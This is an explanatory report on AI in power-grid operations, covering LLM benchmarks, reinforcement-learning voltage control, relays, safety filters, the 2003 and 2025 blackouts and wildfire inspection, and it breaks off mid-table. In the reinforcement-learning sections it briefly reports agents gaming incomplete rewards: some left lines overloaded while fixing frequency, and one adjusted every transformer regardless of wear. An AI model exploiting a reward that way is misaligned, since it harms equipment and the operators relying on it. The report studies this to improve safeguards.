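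*Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) reports that SEA-IT was running on local computers by June 2026. The slides also list obstacles to using AI in grid operations, including confidential training data, extreme events that the AI has never encountered, and the fact that the grid follows "physical laws, not probabilistic outcomes".

### How LLMs perform on grid tasks

Researchers increasingly test LLMs by having them operate engineering software instead of answering from memory. *Knowledge boundary probing and demand-guided intervention for LLM-based power system code generation* (2026) introduces PowerCodeBench, which contains 2,000 requests covering 39 networks. The LLM must write a program for each request, and researchers compare the program's numerical answer with that of a tested reference program. Most failed first attempts are programs that don't run, often because the LLM invented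 a function name or misused a setting.

Failing with an error message is fairly safe, since operators can't mistake the message for advice. A program that runs smoothly but reports the load on the wrong line is much worse. Before trusting such a tool, a control room needs to know how often it gives wrong results without an error, separately from its overall failure rate.

Other tests let the LLM try to repair a simulated grid. In an example from *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), the loss of a line leaves the voltage too high at two points. The agent lowers the voltage settings of generators, repeats the calculation and finds no remaining violations. The researchers count full repairs separately from improvements that leave some violations. This matters because a plan that reduces ten overloads to one could still end in a blackout if the last one is severe.

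*Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) likewise treats the LLM as a source of candidate plans for existing tools to verify. *PS-HalluBench* (November 2026), which tests whether LLMs invent answers about power systems, also concludes that they need numerical solvers, network data and engineering checks. These studies agree that an LLM's output should be checked, but they test software on stored networks, so they don't show how often a tired operator would accept errors that the checks miss.

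### Genesis Mission projects

The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission aims to connect the AI, data and supercomputers of 17 national laboratories. The Department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) reports that the Department selected nearly 300 projects in July, only a few of which concern the grid.

The research closest to operators' work is on failures of several components at once, such as those a large storm causes. *Genesis Mission's AI-Driven Research To Strengthen US Grid* (Medeiros Coad, 2026) describes a team from several laboratories that hopes to analyse these failures much faster and to build on eGridGPT. GridMind, an assistant from Argonne National Laboratory, links separate analysis tools and explains the results. Argonne reports that it "consistently produced correct results" with different AI models, though this is the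 developer's own assessment. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid* describes a $14.2 million project mainly for planners, who would use it to simulate the effect of new loads.

One argument for such tools is that people cannot keep up with data centres, whose demand can change almost instantly, as a researcher quoted by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2026) points out. The AI would sort the data so that a person can make an informed decision. This could help with problems that develop over several minutes, but changes that are over in a second need automatic controls.

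### Automation bias and loss of skill

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a computer's output even when other evidence contradicts it. People may follow wrong advice, or they may miss a problem because the computer didn't flag it. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) recounts an experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which people using a very reliable but imperfect aid made both kinds of mistake and did worse than people with no aid.

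Trained operators may not behave just like these volunteers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. Many of the studies that found it used online workers, who had little reason to check the AI's advice. The effect was much weaker, or absent, when experts did tasks from their own jobs. That is encouraging, although an operator has less time during a storm than an expert reviewing a case at a desk.

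*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) studied people in a control-room experiment with AI recommendations. Those who trusted the AI more tended to react faster, which helps only when the recommendation is right. Those who rated its benefits highly tended to make fewer errors. These are correlations, so the AI may have helped, or people who were doing well may have liked it more.

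There is little direct evidence from grid operators. One early trial of a neural-network assistant for analysing possible failures drew its first lessons from a single participant. Companies should therefore not assume that explanations will keep operators alert, or that operators will accept any advice they are given. This lack of evidence makes simulator tests with deliberately wrong advice more useful.

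Skill loss takes longer to appear. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation leaves people with the hardest cases while taking away the practice they need to handle them. Suppose an operator used to work out the response to 30 line failures a year, and a tool now suggests a good answer to 27 of them, so the operator works out only three. The firefighters Klein studied could act quickly because they had dealt with many fires themselves, and reading correct answers is unlikely to build the same ability.

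Part of the remedy is inexpensive because control rooms already have training simulators. Operators can regularly practise simulated emergencies with the assistant switched off. They can also write down their own diagnosis before seeing the assistant's, though this takes time and so suits ordinary shifts better than emergencies.

### When the alarms stopped in August 2003

The most famous example of false confidence in a control room involved conventional software. On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, a programming error froze the alarm program at FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, and the program gave no warning that it had stopped. Measurements still reached the screens, but no new alarms appeared, so the operators assumed that little was wrong.

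Computer staff noticed the failed servers and restarted one, but did not check with the operators whether the alarms were working. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three major lines failed. People at neighbouring companies phoned about strange readings, but the operators at first gave the calls too little weight because their own screens seemed normal. The regional coordinator could not correct them because its state estimator had also been down for much of the afternoon. An analyst had fixed a problem with it and forgotten to turn its automatic runs back on.

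The uncontrolled cascade began shortly after 16:05. US and Canadian investigators concluded that shedding about 1,500 MW of load around Cleveland and Akron before then could have prevented it. The operators had enough time to act, about an hour after the first of the three lines failed, but for most of that hour they did not know they needed to.

An LLM that read only the alarm list would have made this worse, because it would have found no new alarms and might have written a clear, confident summary saying that the afternoon was calm. The choice of data feed would have mattered more than the choice of model, since an assistant that read the measurements directly could have noticed that lines were out of service.

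A much simpler program, which warns the operator when no alarms have arrived for ten minutes, might also have helped. At 1,000 alarms a day, about seven arrive every ten minutes. If they arrived independently, only about one in 1,000 ten-minute periods would have none. Real alarms come in bursts, so the program would raise some false warnings. A better method is to send a test alarm every minute and use a separate system to alert the operator if it doesn't arrive.

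No AI was involved in the blackout, so it is not evidence that AI is more dangerous than the software it replaces. We also can't conclude that a good assistant would have prevented it, because overgrown trees, poor training and weak coordination also contributed, and somebody would still have had to order the load shedding.

### Two minutes to approve

FirstEnergy's operators had time but lacked information, and an operator could lack both. For example, voltage around a city is falling, and an assistant recommends opening a breaker to redirect the power. If nobody acts within two minutes, the voltage may collapse. Reading the recommendation takes 15 seconds, a new state estimate may take a minute, and phoning the substation takes another minute. The operator can make perhaps one check, and the state estimate would use the same measurements as the assistant.

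Suppose the tool makes 1,000 such recommendations, of which 10 are wrong. An operator who accepts them all lets through 10 errors. An operator who feels uneasy and rejects 100 at random stops one error on average, but also blocks 99 good recommendations. An operator who has no information that the tool lacks can do little better than guess, so their approval adds almost no safety.

Suppose the operator also has a voltage meter that does not send its readings through the assistant or SCADA, and those readings cast doubt on 8 of the 10 wrong recommendations and 5% of the right ones. An operator who follows the meter will stop eight errors and block about 50 good recommendations. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens after a refusal. The operator can reasonably refuse if relays will shed a limited amount of load when the voltage falls too far, but will be under great pressure to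 accept if refusing means the whole city loses power.

Two-minute decisions should be uncommon, because the N-1 rule is meant to leave operators time to recover after a single loss. When several losses are likely, as in a storm, staff can agree that morning which breakers they would open, in what order and under what conditions. The assistant then only has to detect those conditions, and the operator can compare a few numbers with a written plan.

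Operators also need managers to promise in advance to support them if they reasonably reject the computer's advice and turn out to be wrong. An operator who rejects the advice before a city loses power will face harder questions than one who accepted bad advice along with everyone else. Without that promise, most operators with two minutes left to decide will accept the advice.

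## Automatic grid control and protection

Many grid emergencies are over before an operator could read a recommendation, so automatic equipment must handle them. Closed-loop grid control measures voltage, frequency or line flows and adjusts equipment to keep them within limits, without a person approving each change. Protection disconnects faulty equipment. If a town's voltage drifts 2% low, a control system raises it by adjusting a transformer. If a tree falls on the line to the town, protection relays open the breakers at both ends.

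A control system can usually correct a small mistake a few seconds or minutes later, when the next measurement arrives. A relay has a few hundredths of a second to make one decision, and a wrong decision either leaves a fault connected or disconnects a healthy line.

### The two ways a relay can fail

A common type, the distance relay, divides the voltage at its end of the line by the current. During a short circuit, the current rises and the voltage falls, so the ratio drops. The relay trips if the ratio falls below a fixed setting.

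If the relay fails to trip, current keeps flowing into the fault. Backup equipment acts a few tenths of a second later, but it has to disconnect more of the grid. For example, if five lines meet at a substation and the breaker on the faulty one stays closed, the backup may have to open the breakers on the other four. Meanwhile, low voltage from the fault can stall motors, and generators may fall out of step with the rest of the grid.

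A relay that trips needlessly disconnects a healthy line and shifts its power onto neighbouring lines. The uncontrolled cascade of August 2003 began when a relay disconnected a line that had no fault. Heavy current and low voltage had pushed the ratio of voltage to current below the relay's setting, so the relay tripped when the line's capacity was badly needed. FERC later limited relay settings to prevent this error.

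Adding a second relay reduces either missed faults or needless trips, but increases the other. Suppose each relay misses one fault in 1,000 and trips needlessly once in 50 years, and the two fail independently. If either relay can open the breaker, both miss only one fault in a million, but needless trips happen once in 25 years. If the breaker opens only when both relays trip, needless trips almost disappear, but about one fault in 500 stays connected.

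Needless trips would be the harder problem for a learned relay. A relay that checks its line 1,000 times a second makes about 32 billion decisions a year. If its model wrongly detected a fault in one of every billion checks, the relay would disconnect the line needlessly about 32 times a year. Engineers could require the model to detect a fault in several checks in a row before the relay trips, but consecutive measurements are nearly identical, so a model that misclassifies one will often misclassify the next.

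### Machine learning in relays

The PSRC, the relay engineers' committee of the IEEE (a professional association for electrical engineers), has surveyed uses of AI in protection. Its report, *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (2023), lists two existing applications and a longer set of emerging ones.

One existing application uses a neural network to help decide when to reconnect a line after a fault. Most high-voltage lines have three conductors, and when lightning strikes one, relays can disconnect that conductor alone. The other two still induce some voltage in it, which can keep a weak "secondary arc" burning at the fault. If the relay reconnects the conductor too early, the fault returns and the whole line may have to trip. The neural network detects when the arc has gone out, instead of waiting for a fixed period as a simple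 timer does. Its mistakes are fairly easy to contain because it only affects reconnection, and conventional protection still disconnects the fault.

The other application searches for good settings for distance relays, and the committee gives a real example on a 115,000-volt line. Engineers can check the proposed settings before loading them onto the relay, which still follows a fixed rule.

The emerging applications include locating faults from the electrical waves they send along a line, predicting which generators will fall out of step, and detecting fallen lines that draw too little current to trip an ordinary relay. PSRC's criteria for accepting AI in the field include gradual introduction, tests of the main risk scenarios and redundancy.

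*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu et al., 2024) describes relay protection as unsuitable for reinforcement learning. Training cannot cover every possible fault, and the controller might respond too late. It would also add little, since a fixed rule already detects most short circuits quickly. Learned models are more useful for problems that fixed rules handle badly, such as the secondary arc.

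### Isolating faults on local lines

Distribution companies also use automatic switches to limit how many customers a fault affects. Suppose a local line serves 2,000 homes in four equal sections separated by switches, and a tree falls on the second section.

1. The breaker at the substation opens, and all 2,000 homes lose power.
2. The breaker closes again after a second or so, because many faults, such as a branch brushing a wire, clear themselves. This one has not, so the breaker reopens and stays open.
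3. The first switch recorded a surge of current and the second did not, so the fault must lie between them.
4. The software opens both switches, which isolates the second section.
5. It closes the substation breaker to restore the first section. It then connects the third and fourth sections to a neighbouring line, if that line has enough spare capacity.

After a fault, about 1,500 homes may have power again within a minute or two, while the other 500 wait for a repair crew. The basic method of restoring power needs only fixed rules, but a learned model could estimate where the fault is when there are few sensors, or predict how much power the restored homes will draw.

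Someone could be injured if a model gets a fault's location wrong. If it placed this fault in the third section, the software would isolate that section and send power back into the fallen wire in the second. A relay should trip again quickly, but perhaps not before the wire shocked somebody standing beside it. The software should therefore not restore power when current readings from the switches contradict the model's location for the fault.

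| Task | Usual method | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting a fault | Fixed rules in a relay | Mostly research |
| Reconnecting one conductor | Timer | Neural network, already in use |
| Choosing relay settings | Engineers' calculations | Search software, used on a real line |
| Isolating a local fault | Fixed switching rules | Can help estimate position and demand |
| Regional voltage control | Local controllers and operators | Reinforcement learning, in pilots |
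| Emergency load shedding | Fixed frequency or voltage limits | Reinforcement learning, in simulation |

### Training a controller by trial and error

Reinforcement learning suits problems where many devices affect one another and no simple rule gives the best combination of settings. Regional voltage control is an example, because changing one generator's voltage alters the flow of reactive power across the whole area.

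*On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes such a controller, built for Zhangjiagang, a city in Jiangsu province, China. The city's high-voltage network has 45 substations, about 100 lines and five power plants with 12 generators. The controller, or agent, has four main elements.

- The state is what the agent observes: voltages and power flows across the network, a few hundred numbers in all.
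- The action is a voltage setting for each of the five plants.
- The simulator is the power-flow program that control-room staff already use. It calculates what the network would do with those settings.
- The reward is a score. The agent loses points for voltages or line flows outside their limits. If everything is within limits, it earns at least 50 points for reducing the energy lost in the lines, and more for larger reductions. It loses 100 points if losses rise by 2% or more.

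At first, the agent tries settings almost at random. After each attempt, the training program adjusts the neural network's weights to make high-scoring actions more likely. The Jiangsu agent did badly on about the first 150 snapshots of the grid and much better after that. Those early attempts would be unsafe on a real city's supply, so training requires a simulator.

Realistic simulators are hard to build and can be slow to run. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Energy Consumption in Smart Grid Systems* (2026) replaces the simulator with a learned approximation. An imperfect approximation worked well when it obeyed basic physical laws, but approximations based only on raw data were unsuitable for training a controller for a real system.

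The reward used to train a control agent also has to cover every grid condition that matters. *Coordinated Frequency Control through Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested agents on operating data from the East China Grid. Three of them corrected every frequency problem but left lines overloaded in 16, 68 and 86 cases, which a check of frequency alone would have missed.

### Rerouting power

An operator can sometimes relieve an overloaded line by changing how lines connect inside a substation. The electricity then takes a different path, and no power plant has to change its output. The number of possible arrangements grows very fast with the size of the substation. A substation with seven connected lines, generators and loads may have 55 useful arrangements, while a large one can have more than 65,000.

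RTE, the French transmission operator, created the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions to encourage work on this problem. Competitors' software operated a simulated grid in five-minute steps while demand, wind and solar output changed. In later rounds, a simulated opponent also disconnected lines without warning. An entry scored well if it kept the grid running at low cost, and a blackout ended its attempt.

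*Winning the L2RPN Challenge*, cited in the survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), describes the method that won one of the 2020 competitions. The method evaluated the grid arrangement that would exist just after switching, instead of scoring each switching action separately. But competition scores are a poor guide to how well reinforcement learning works in general, because entrants chose their own inputs and usually allowed their agents only a small set of actions.

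Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), in *RL2Grid*, worked with several grid operators to make a fairer comparison. Their reward at each step is

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{survive}} + \beta R_{\text{overload}} + \eta R_{\text{cost}}$$

The first term rewards keeping the grid running, the second rewards spare capacity and penalises overloads, and the third penalises expensive changes to power plants. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\eta$ set how much each term counts. A score of 1 for survival means the grid ran for a full simulated month.

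The best standard algorithm kept a small grid with 14 substations running for 74% of the month. Adding a rule to do nothing while every line was below 95% of its capacity raised this to 99%. On grids with 36 and 118 substations, no tested combination kept the power running for more than 29% of the month, or about nine days. Agents that changed plants' output instead of rerouting power kept no grid running for more than 25% of the month.

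These scores understate what specialists can achieve, since Marchesini and colleagues used standard algorithms and limited computing time. But even the largest test grid was small compared with real transmission networks, which can have thousands of connection points. Operators must also follow the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to withstand the loss of any single component, while the benchmark simulates random losses without checking every possible one.

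Penalizing a controller for unsafe actions during training does not guarantee that it will obey safety limits afterward. On a 14-substation grid, an agent trained with explicit safety limits controlled the grid poorly and overloaded lines more severely than agents trained without them. Marchesini and colleagues suspect that the limits made the task too hard to learn.

### Shedding load in an emergency

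A short circuit may stall air-conditioner motors, which then draw so much current that voltage stays low after the fault is gone. Disconnecting some customers can let the voltage recover. Conventional relays do this when voltage stays below a fixed level for a set time, but each relay measures voltage only at its own location.

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) published early work on a learned alternative to fixed voltage relays in 2019. In one test on a simulated grid with 39 connection points, an agent trained by reinforcement learning decided many times during the first few seconds after a fault whether to disconnect blocks of load at several places. The reward penalised low voltage and disconnected load, with a very large penalty if voltage did not recover in time. In simulation, the agent generally performed better than the relays. PNNL later extended the work to larger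 grids in a project called HADREC.

An AI agent can shed load where it helps most, but it has only a few seconds to act, so nobody can veto a mistake. A sensible compromise is to train the agent on thousands of simulated faults, then have engineers use its decisions to improve the fixed relay settings. This loses some of the benefit, but the relays still follow fixed rules that engineers can test.

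### What the Jiangsu software was allowed to do

The Jiangsu agent is one of the best-documented attempts to use reinforcement learning in a working control centre. The software was installed in Jiangsu Electric Power's control centre in November 2019 and exchanged data with the centre's energy management system every five minutes.

Between 3 December 2019 and 13 January 2020, the team collected 7,249 snapshots of the grid. The agent gave valid settings for 99.41% of them, all but about 43. Voltage problems appeared in 1,019 snapshots, and the agent fully solved them in 1,014 and reduced them in the other five. It also cut line losses by an average of 3.6%.

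Diao and colleagues write that the agent "adjusted" the generators' settings every five minutes, but they also describe the results as numerical simulations based on live data. They present closed-loop control as a separate pilot, still under way, in which the agent's commands would switch devices that raise or lower voltage in a small zone. Most likely, the agent calculated settings for a real grid but had no authority to send them to the generators. The percentages therefore show how its settings performed in the simulator. The team made the test set by shuffling repeated copies of the snapshots, so many test cases probably had an identical copy in the training data.

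A companion study, *Rethink AI-based Power Grid Control* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2020), suggests the task was easier than it sounds. It used 10,433 snapshots with voltage or line-flow problems from the same control centre. Choosing settings at random solved nearly 99% of them, after about 12 attempts on average. The agent trained by reinforcement learning needed only one attempt but left 22 of 1,000 test cases unsolved. An identical network, trained only to copy successful random attempts, left 21 unsolved. Reinforcement learning saved time compared with random choice but wasn't necessary, and a few cases seemed impossible to solve by changing generator voltages alone.

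### When the real grid differs from the training model

ISO New England, which operates the grid in six north-eastern US states, helped test how AI voltage controllers perform after training on an inaccurate grid model. In *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained controllers with errors of up to 20% in the electrical properties of lines, then tested them on the correct model. On a 200-point test grid, the controllers still corrected voltages almost as well, although line losses were sometimes higher.

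The team also trained an agent on ISO New England's network model, using 20 selected cases in which one or two lines failed. The agent then solved ten new cases, in 5,000 test scenarios, with a single adjustment each time. This is encouraging, but all the tests were simulations, and ten cases are very few for a model with about 3,400 lines and other branches.

An agent can correct the voltage in a way that operators would dislike. In 2,605 of 10,000 test cases, one agent changed the settings of all 17 adjustable transformers, because its reward did not count unnecessary changes, even though each change wears the equipment. When the team added a small bonus for leaving transformers alone, the agent still adjusted as many as 16 in some cases. With a larger bonus, it never adjusted more than 11.

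### Limits, fallback and shadow running

The simplest safeguard is a hard limit on commands. The Jiangsu agent could choose voltage settings from 90% to 110% of the nominal value, although the network's permitted range was 97% to 107%. A few lines of conventional code could reject any setting outside the permitted range. Another limit could allow only one substation to switch at a time, which gives operators a chance to see the effect. But several commands that are each within limits can be dangerous together.

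The second safeguard is a fallback to conventional control when data stop arriving, the software crashes or results look wrong. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) lists the ability to take manual control among the conditions for control-room staff to accept a new tool. The switch to manual control must work on a separate computer, and operators have to practise using it. Fallback is harder if the AI has already rearranged the grid in a way the conventional controller was not designed for. Engineers can reduce this problem by allowing only arrangements that would remain secure if the AI stopped.

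An AI's confidence score, which is its estimate of its own reliability, is a poor trigger for fallback because it can stay high in unfamiliar conditions. PNNL's *An Electric Grid That Thinks Ahead* (2024) reports a confidence score of 85% for an algorithm trained on data from the Eastern Interconnection. Scores that included human experts' judgement predicted some of the algorithm's behaviour that its own scores did not.

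In shadow running, the AI receives live data and calculates commands, but the conventional system stays in control. Engineers compare the two systems' commands for weeks or months. Showing an error rate below one in 10,000 takes roughly 30,000 independent, error-free tests. A controller that makes a decision every five minutes would reach 30,000 decisions in about 104 days, but conditions in neighbouring five-minute periods are too similar for the decisions to count as independent tests, and the 104 days may not include a single emergency. Shadow running also cannot show how the real grid would respond to a series of the AI's commands, because those commands are not carried out.

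### A filter between the AI and the grid

A safety filter checks each proposed action and, if necessary, replaces it with the nearest permitted one. If the AI proposes action $a_{\text{AI}}$, the filter solves

$$\min_a \; \lVert a - a_{\text{AI}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_0 + S a \le V^{\max}, \quad a^{\min} \le a \le a^{\max}$$

Here $a$ is the action the filter will send, $V_0$ is the present voltage, and $S$ is the model's estimate of how much each part of the action changes the voltage. The first condition keeps voltage below its maximum, and the second keeps each device within its range. A real filter would also enforce minimum voltages and limits on line flows.

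Suppose a substation is at 415 kilovolts (kV) and its limit is 420 kV. The AI proposes that two power plants increase their reactive power by 100 and 150 units, because a higher voltage would reduce losses. According to the grid model, each unit from the first plant raises the voltage by 0.04 kV and each unit from the second by 0.02 kV. The predicted voltage is

$$415 + 0.04 \times 100 + 0.02 \times 150 = 422 \text{ kV}$$

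which is 2 kV too high. The nearest permitted action is 60 and 130 units, which gives exactly 420 kV. The filter cuts the first plant's increase more because that plant has more effect on the voltage.

Now suppose a nearby line is out of service but the model still shows it as connected. The network is weaker, and each unit really raises the voltage by 0.06 or 0.03 kV. The filtered action takes the substation to

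$$415 + 0.06 \times 60 + 0.03 \times 130 = 422.5 \text{ kV}$$

The filter has approved an action that breaks the limit, and its calculation does not show the violation. The filter still helped, because the original proposal would have produced 425.5 kV. But if the AI learned from the same faulty model, its agreement with the filter is no evidence that the action is safe.

Engineers can set the filter to allow for every effect being up to 50% larger than the model predicts. It would then permit about 27 and 113 units, which stays within the limit even with the line out. On normal days, the voltage would reach only about 418 kV, so the company would give up some of the savings. A voltage relay that measures the substation directly provides a further safeguard.

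Su and colleagues distinguish this kind of filter from a shield, which applies rules that engineers worked out before training, such as a ban on discharging a battery below 10%. Both methods can enforce strict limits in theory, but both can fail if the model of the grid is wrong. A filter can also fail if it approximates a curved relationship with a straight line, or if it handles only one broken limit at a time. During a severe disturbance there may be no permitted action, so engineers have to decide in advance what the filter should do in that case.

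### Proving what a neural network will do

Testing a neural network on a million examples can miss a small range of inputs that produces a dangerous command. Engineers can use a formal check to try to prove that no such input exists. They specify a range of inputs, such as all voltages between 95% and 105%, and a forbidden output, such as an instruction to raise a voltage that is already above its limit. A solver then finds an input that produces the forbidden output, proves that none exists, or runs out of time.

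Formal checks are possible because many neural networks consist of simple units that are either off or pass on a weighted sum. For a given pattern of on and off units, the whole network is one linear formula, which a solver can check for a whole region of inputs at once. A network with 100 such units could have about $10^{30}$ patterns, so solvers rule out large groups of them together, much as scheduling software rules out combinations of power plants. The networks for Jiangsu had two to five layers of 64 units, so formal checks are more realistic for them than for an LLM.

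A proof covers only the property and inputs that engineers specified. It cannot show that a sensor is accurate or that the engineers included every dangerous condition. Proving that the grid stays stable is harder, because the solver must also model the grid's physics. Formal checks are most useful for small neural networks with narrow tasks, such as setting the reactive power of one solar plant.

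### The 2024 prediction about autonomy

In its April 2024 assessment, the US Department of Energy judged that AI was unlikely to take autonomous, active control of the grid in the near term. At the end of 2026, the public evidence still supports that judgement for large transmission networks. Su and colleagues write that most work on safe reinforcement learning in power systems remains theoretical, and that researchers rarely train or test it on a real grid.

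Closed-loop learning is more common in equipment connected to the grid. Su and colleagues list an automatic tuner on four gas turbines in Dubai and combustion control at four large coal-fired power plants in China. Reinforcement learning has also adjusted cooling at Google's data centres, where a local control system checked each action before carrying it out. A bad command there might overheat some computers, but conventional controls could take over, and the effect on the grid would be minimal.

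The prediction was too broad if "active control" includes small decisions. The neural network that detects secondary arcs influences when a line reconnects, and no operator approves its output. Learned models already set some limits that market software uses, as in Finland, and can control large numbers of home batteries and vehicles. AI is therefore entering grid control through narrow functions, which a company may miss if it waits for an "autonomous grid" project before reviewing its safeguards.

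### The Iberian blackout

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows how much damage failed voltage control can do even when AI is not involved. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) attributes the blackout to a combination of weaknesses in control and protection.

Many renewable plants in Spain operated at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power stayed in proportion to their output. A plant producing 100 MW might absorb 20 units of reactive power, which holds voltage down. If its output fell to 50 MW, it would absorb only 10 units, even if the voltage was already too high. Some conventional generators also did not provide the voltage support the rules required.

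Operators could also lower the voltage with shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. They had disconnected some earlier, when oscillations were making the voltage low, and at 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. Staff had to switch the reactors manually and had no time to connect the rest.

Protection then made the control problem worse. Spain allowed up to 435 kV on its 400 kV network, while Portugal allowed 420 kV. Spain's higher limit left little margin before generators disconnected to protect their equipment. Many generators had protection settings that broke the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. Each disconnection could also remove reactive power absorption that the rest of the grid needed.

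Spain's alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected within 24 seconds of the first large loss. Spain and Portugal lost all their electricity demand, 25,638 MW and 5,900 MW respectively, according to Digital Substation. Restoring supply took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal. Balkan Green Energy News reported in April 2026 that high voltage also caused a blackout in North Macedonia.

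An AI controller like the one in Jiangsu, which ran every five minutes, would probably not have run during those 24 seconds. It might have helped earlier, since Spain's voltage had begun to vary significantly at 10:30, but only if it could control the reactors and plants responded to its voltage settings. Simpler measures would have addressed the causes more directly: switching reactors automatically at a fixed voltage, and making renewable plants adjust their reactive power when voltage changes. ENTSO-E stresses that the technology for its recommendations already exists.

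The blackout is also a difficult test for any future AI that sheds load. Disconnecting customers would help counter the falling frequency but would push the already high voltage higher. Training only on low-voltage emergencies would not have prepared an agent for this conflict. Even a simulator built from decades of earlier European blackouts would have omitted it, because none of them was of this kind.

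## Inspection, wildfire prevention and line work

Power lines run through forests, fields and streets, so a fault can hurt people outside the electricity industry. In November 2018, a worn hook broke on a PG&E transmission line in northern California and started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. AI played no part in that failure, but electricity companies now use it to look for worn parts and to decide when a line is too dangerous to leave on.

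| Use of AI | Decision that follows | If it misses a danger | If it raises a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing photos of poles and wires | What to repair first | A part fails and may start a fire | A crew makes a wasted visit |
| Analysing trees from satellites | Which trees to cut | A tree falls on a live line | A crew inspects or cuts a healthy tree |
| Detecting smoke by camera | Whether to send firefighters | The fire grows before they arrive | Firefighters make a wasted trip |
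| Predicting storm damage | How many repair crews to call in | Outages last longer and fallen wires lie unguarded | Crews wait with nothing to do |
| Predicting wildfire risk | Whether to cut power in advance | A line starts a fire | People lose power needlessly |
| Detecting fallen wires | Whether to disconnect a line | A live wire stays on the ground | People lose power needlessly |

### Finding worn parts in photographs

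PG&E inspected about 220,000 poles from the air in 2024. To automate part of this work, engineers train an image model on photographs in which people have marked each part and defect. The model then outlines the objects it detects in a new photograph and gives each label a confidence score. An inspector reviews the results and decides whether to order a repair and how soon.

PG&E's "Waldo" model identifies connectors, the fittings that join wires. At least 14 types are in use, and three of them caused 65% of connector fires between 2021 and 2024, but PG&E had no record of which poles had them. According to Filsinger Energy Partners' *PG&E Independent Safety Monitor Status Update Report* (2026), Waldo's precision for those three types was between 79% and 94% in tests, so 6% to 21% of its identifications were wrong. The report does not give a miss rate, the share of risky connectors that Waldo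 overlooks.

Waldo has examined about 300,000 poles that are exempt from yearly brush clearing and flagged high-risk connectors at about 160,000 locations. If Waldo is as precise in the field as it was in testing, roughly 10,000 to 34,000 of those findings are wrong. PG&E may use the results to choose where to clear brush, so a false finding would waste a crew's time. A missed connector would leave the pole exempt, as it was before. The miss rate would matter much more if PG&E stopped clearing other poles because Waldo found no high-risk connectors on them.

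Better photographs may help as much as better models. In a PG&E trial that took close-up pictures along the wires, inspectors found 2,044 splices, whereas regular drone inspections of the same spans had found 774. A model that analysed only the regular photographs would probably have missed many of the additional splices.

Inspections also prevent fires only if somebody repairs the defects they find. In June 2021, PG&E staff recorded a wrongly installed clamp that was due for repair within a year. They checked it again in 2022, 2023 and 2024, saw no change and left it in place. In 2025 it failed and started a fire. Energy Safety (2026), the California office that reviews wildfire plans, has approved a PG&E plan that includes machine learning models of equipment health. Those models could help planners prioritize overdue repairs, but they could also add to the backlog.

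### Trees, smoke and storms

Overstory uses satellite images to show utilities which trees threaten their lines, and people in the field decide what to cut. Scientific American reports that PG&E, an Overstory customer, had nearly 50% fewer fires with vegetation as a suspected cause in 2025 than in 2024. This figure comes from PG&E and doesn't measure how many dangerous trees the software misses. The drop also can't be attributed entirely to the software, because 2025 had milder weather and PG&E was expanding other fire precautions.

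Newer Overstory models also use past outages and fires, the age of equipment and the weather, according to T&D World's *Overstory Launches Industry-First AI Models to Predict Outages and Wildfires*. Past fires can be misleading training data. If crews have cut trees along a dangerous line every year, the line will have had few fires, and a model without data on the cutting may rate it as safe. A satellite can also miss rot at the base of a tree whose crown still looks green.

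Even when a warning is correct, the trees may not be cut quickly. In February 2026, PG&E had about 167,000 unresolved obstacles to tree work, such as missing environmental permits, and about a quarter of them had lasted more than 360 days.

Smoke cameras help after a fire has started. Software compares successive images and flags anything that looks like a growing plume. A person usually checks the image before alerting the fire service, because fog and dust can look similar. Avista, a utility in the north-western United States, has 21 cameras. *Wildfire Resiliency and GIS at Avista* (Ugaldea and Larkin, 2025) reports that early detection has improved outcomes, but gives no miss or false alarm rates. If the software misses a fire, someone may still report it, though this is less likely at night or in remote country, where the cameras are most useful.

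Storm models learn from past damage, wind forecasts, soil moisture and the number of trees near lines. Suppose a model predicts 200 damaged sites, so a utility calls in 25 crews that can each repair four sites a day and should finish in two days. If the storm damages 600 sites, the work will take six days unless more crews come, who may have to drive from another state. Meanwhile, some fallen wires may still be live with nobody guarding them. Managers can limit this risk by planning for the worst plausible storm as well as the most likely one.

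### Cutting the power before a fire

In dry, windy weather, a utility may switch off a line before anything breaks. A model can estimate the chance that the line will start a serious fire, but people have to decide what chance is high enough to justify a power cut. In the simplest version, the company cuts the power when

$$p \times L > C, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C}{L}$$

where $p$ is the chance of a serious fire if the line stays on, $L$ is the harm the fire would do, and $C$ is the harm the power cut would do. If a fire would be 200 times as harmful as a cut, the threshold is 0.5%. Better weather data can improve the estimate of $p$, but the threshold also depends on how the company values a burnt house against a day without electricity.

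In a hypothetical region, ten serious fires would start in a season if the company never cut the power. Each cut lasts one day and affects 2,000 people, 20 of whom depend on medical equipment such as ventilators.

| Model and threshold | Cuts | Fires prevented | Fires that still start | Total days without power for people on medical equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model, high threshold | 30 | 5 | 5 | 600 |
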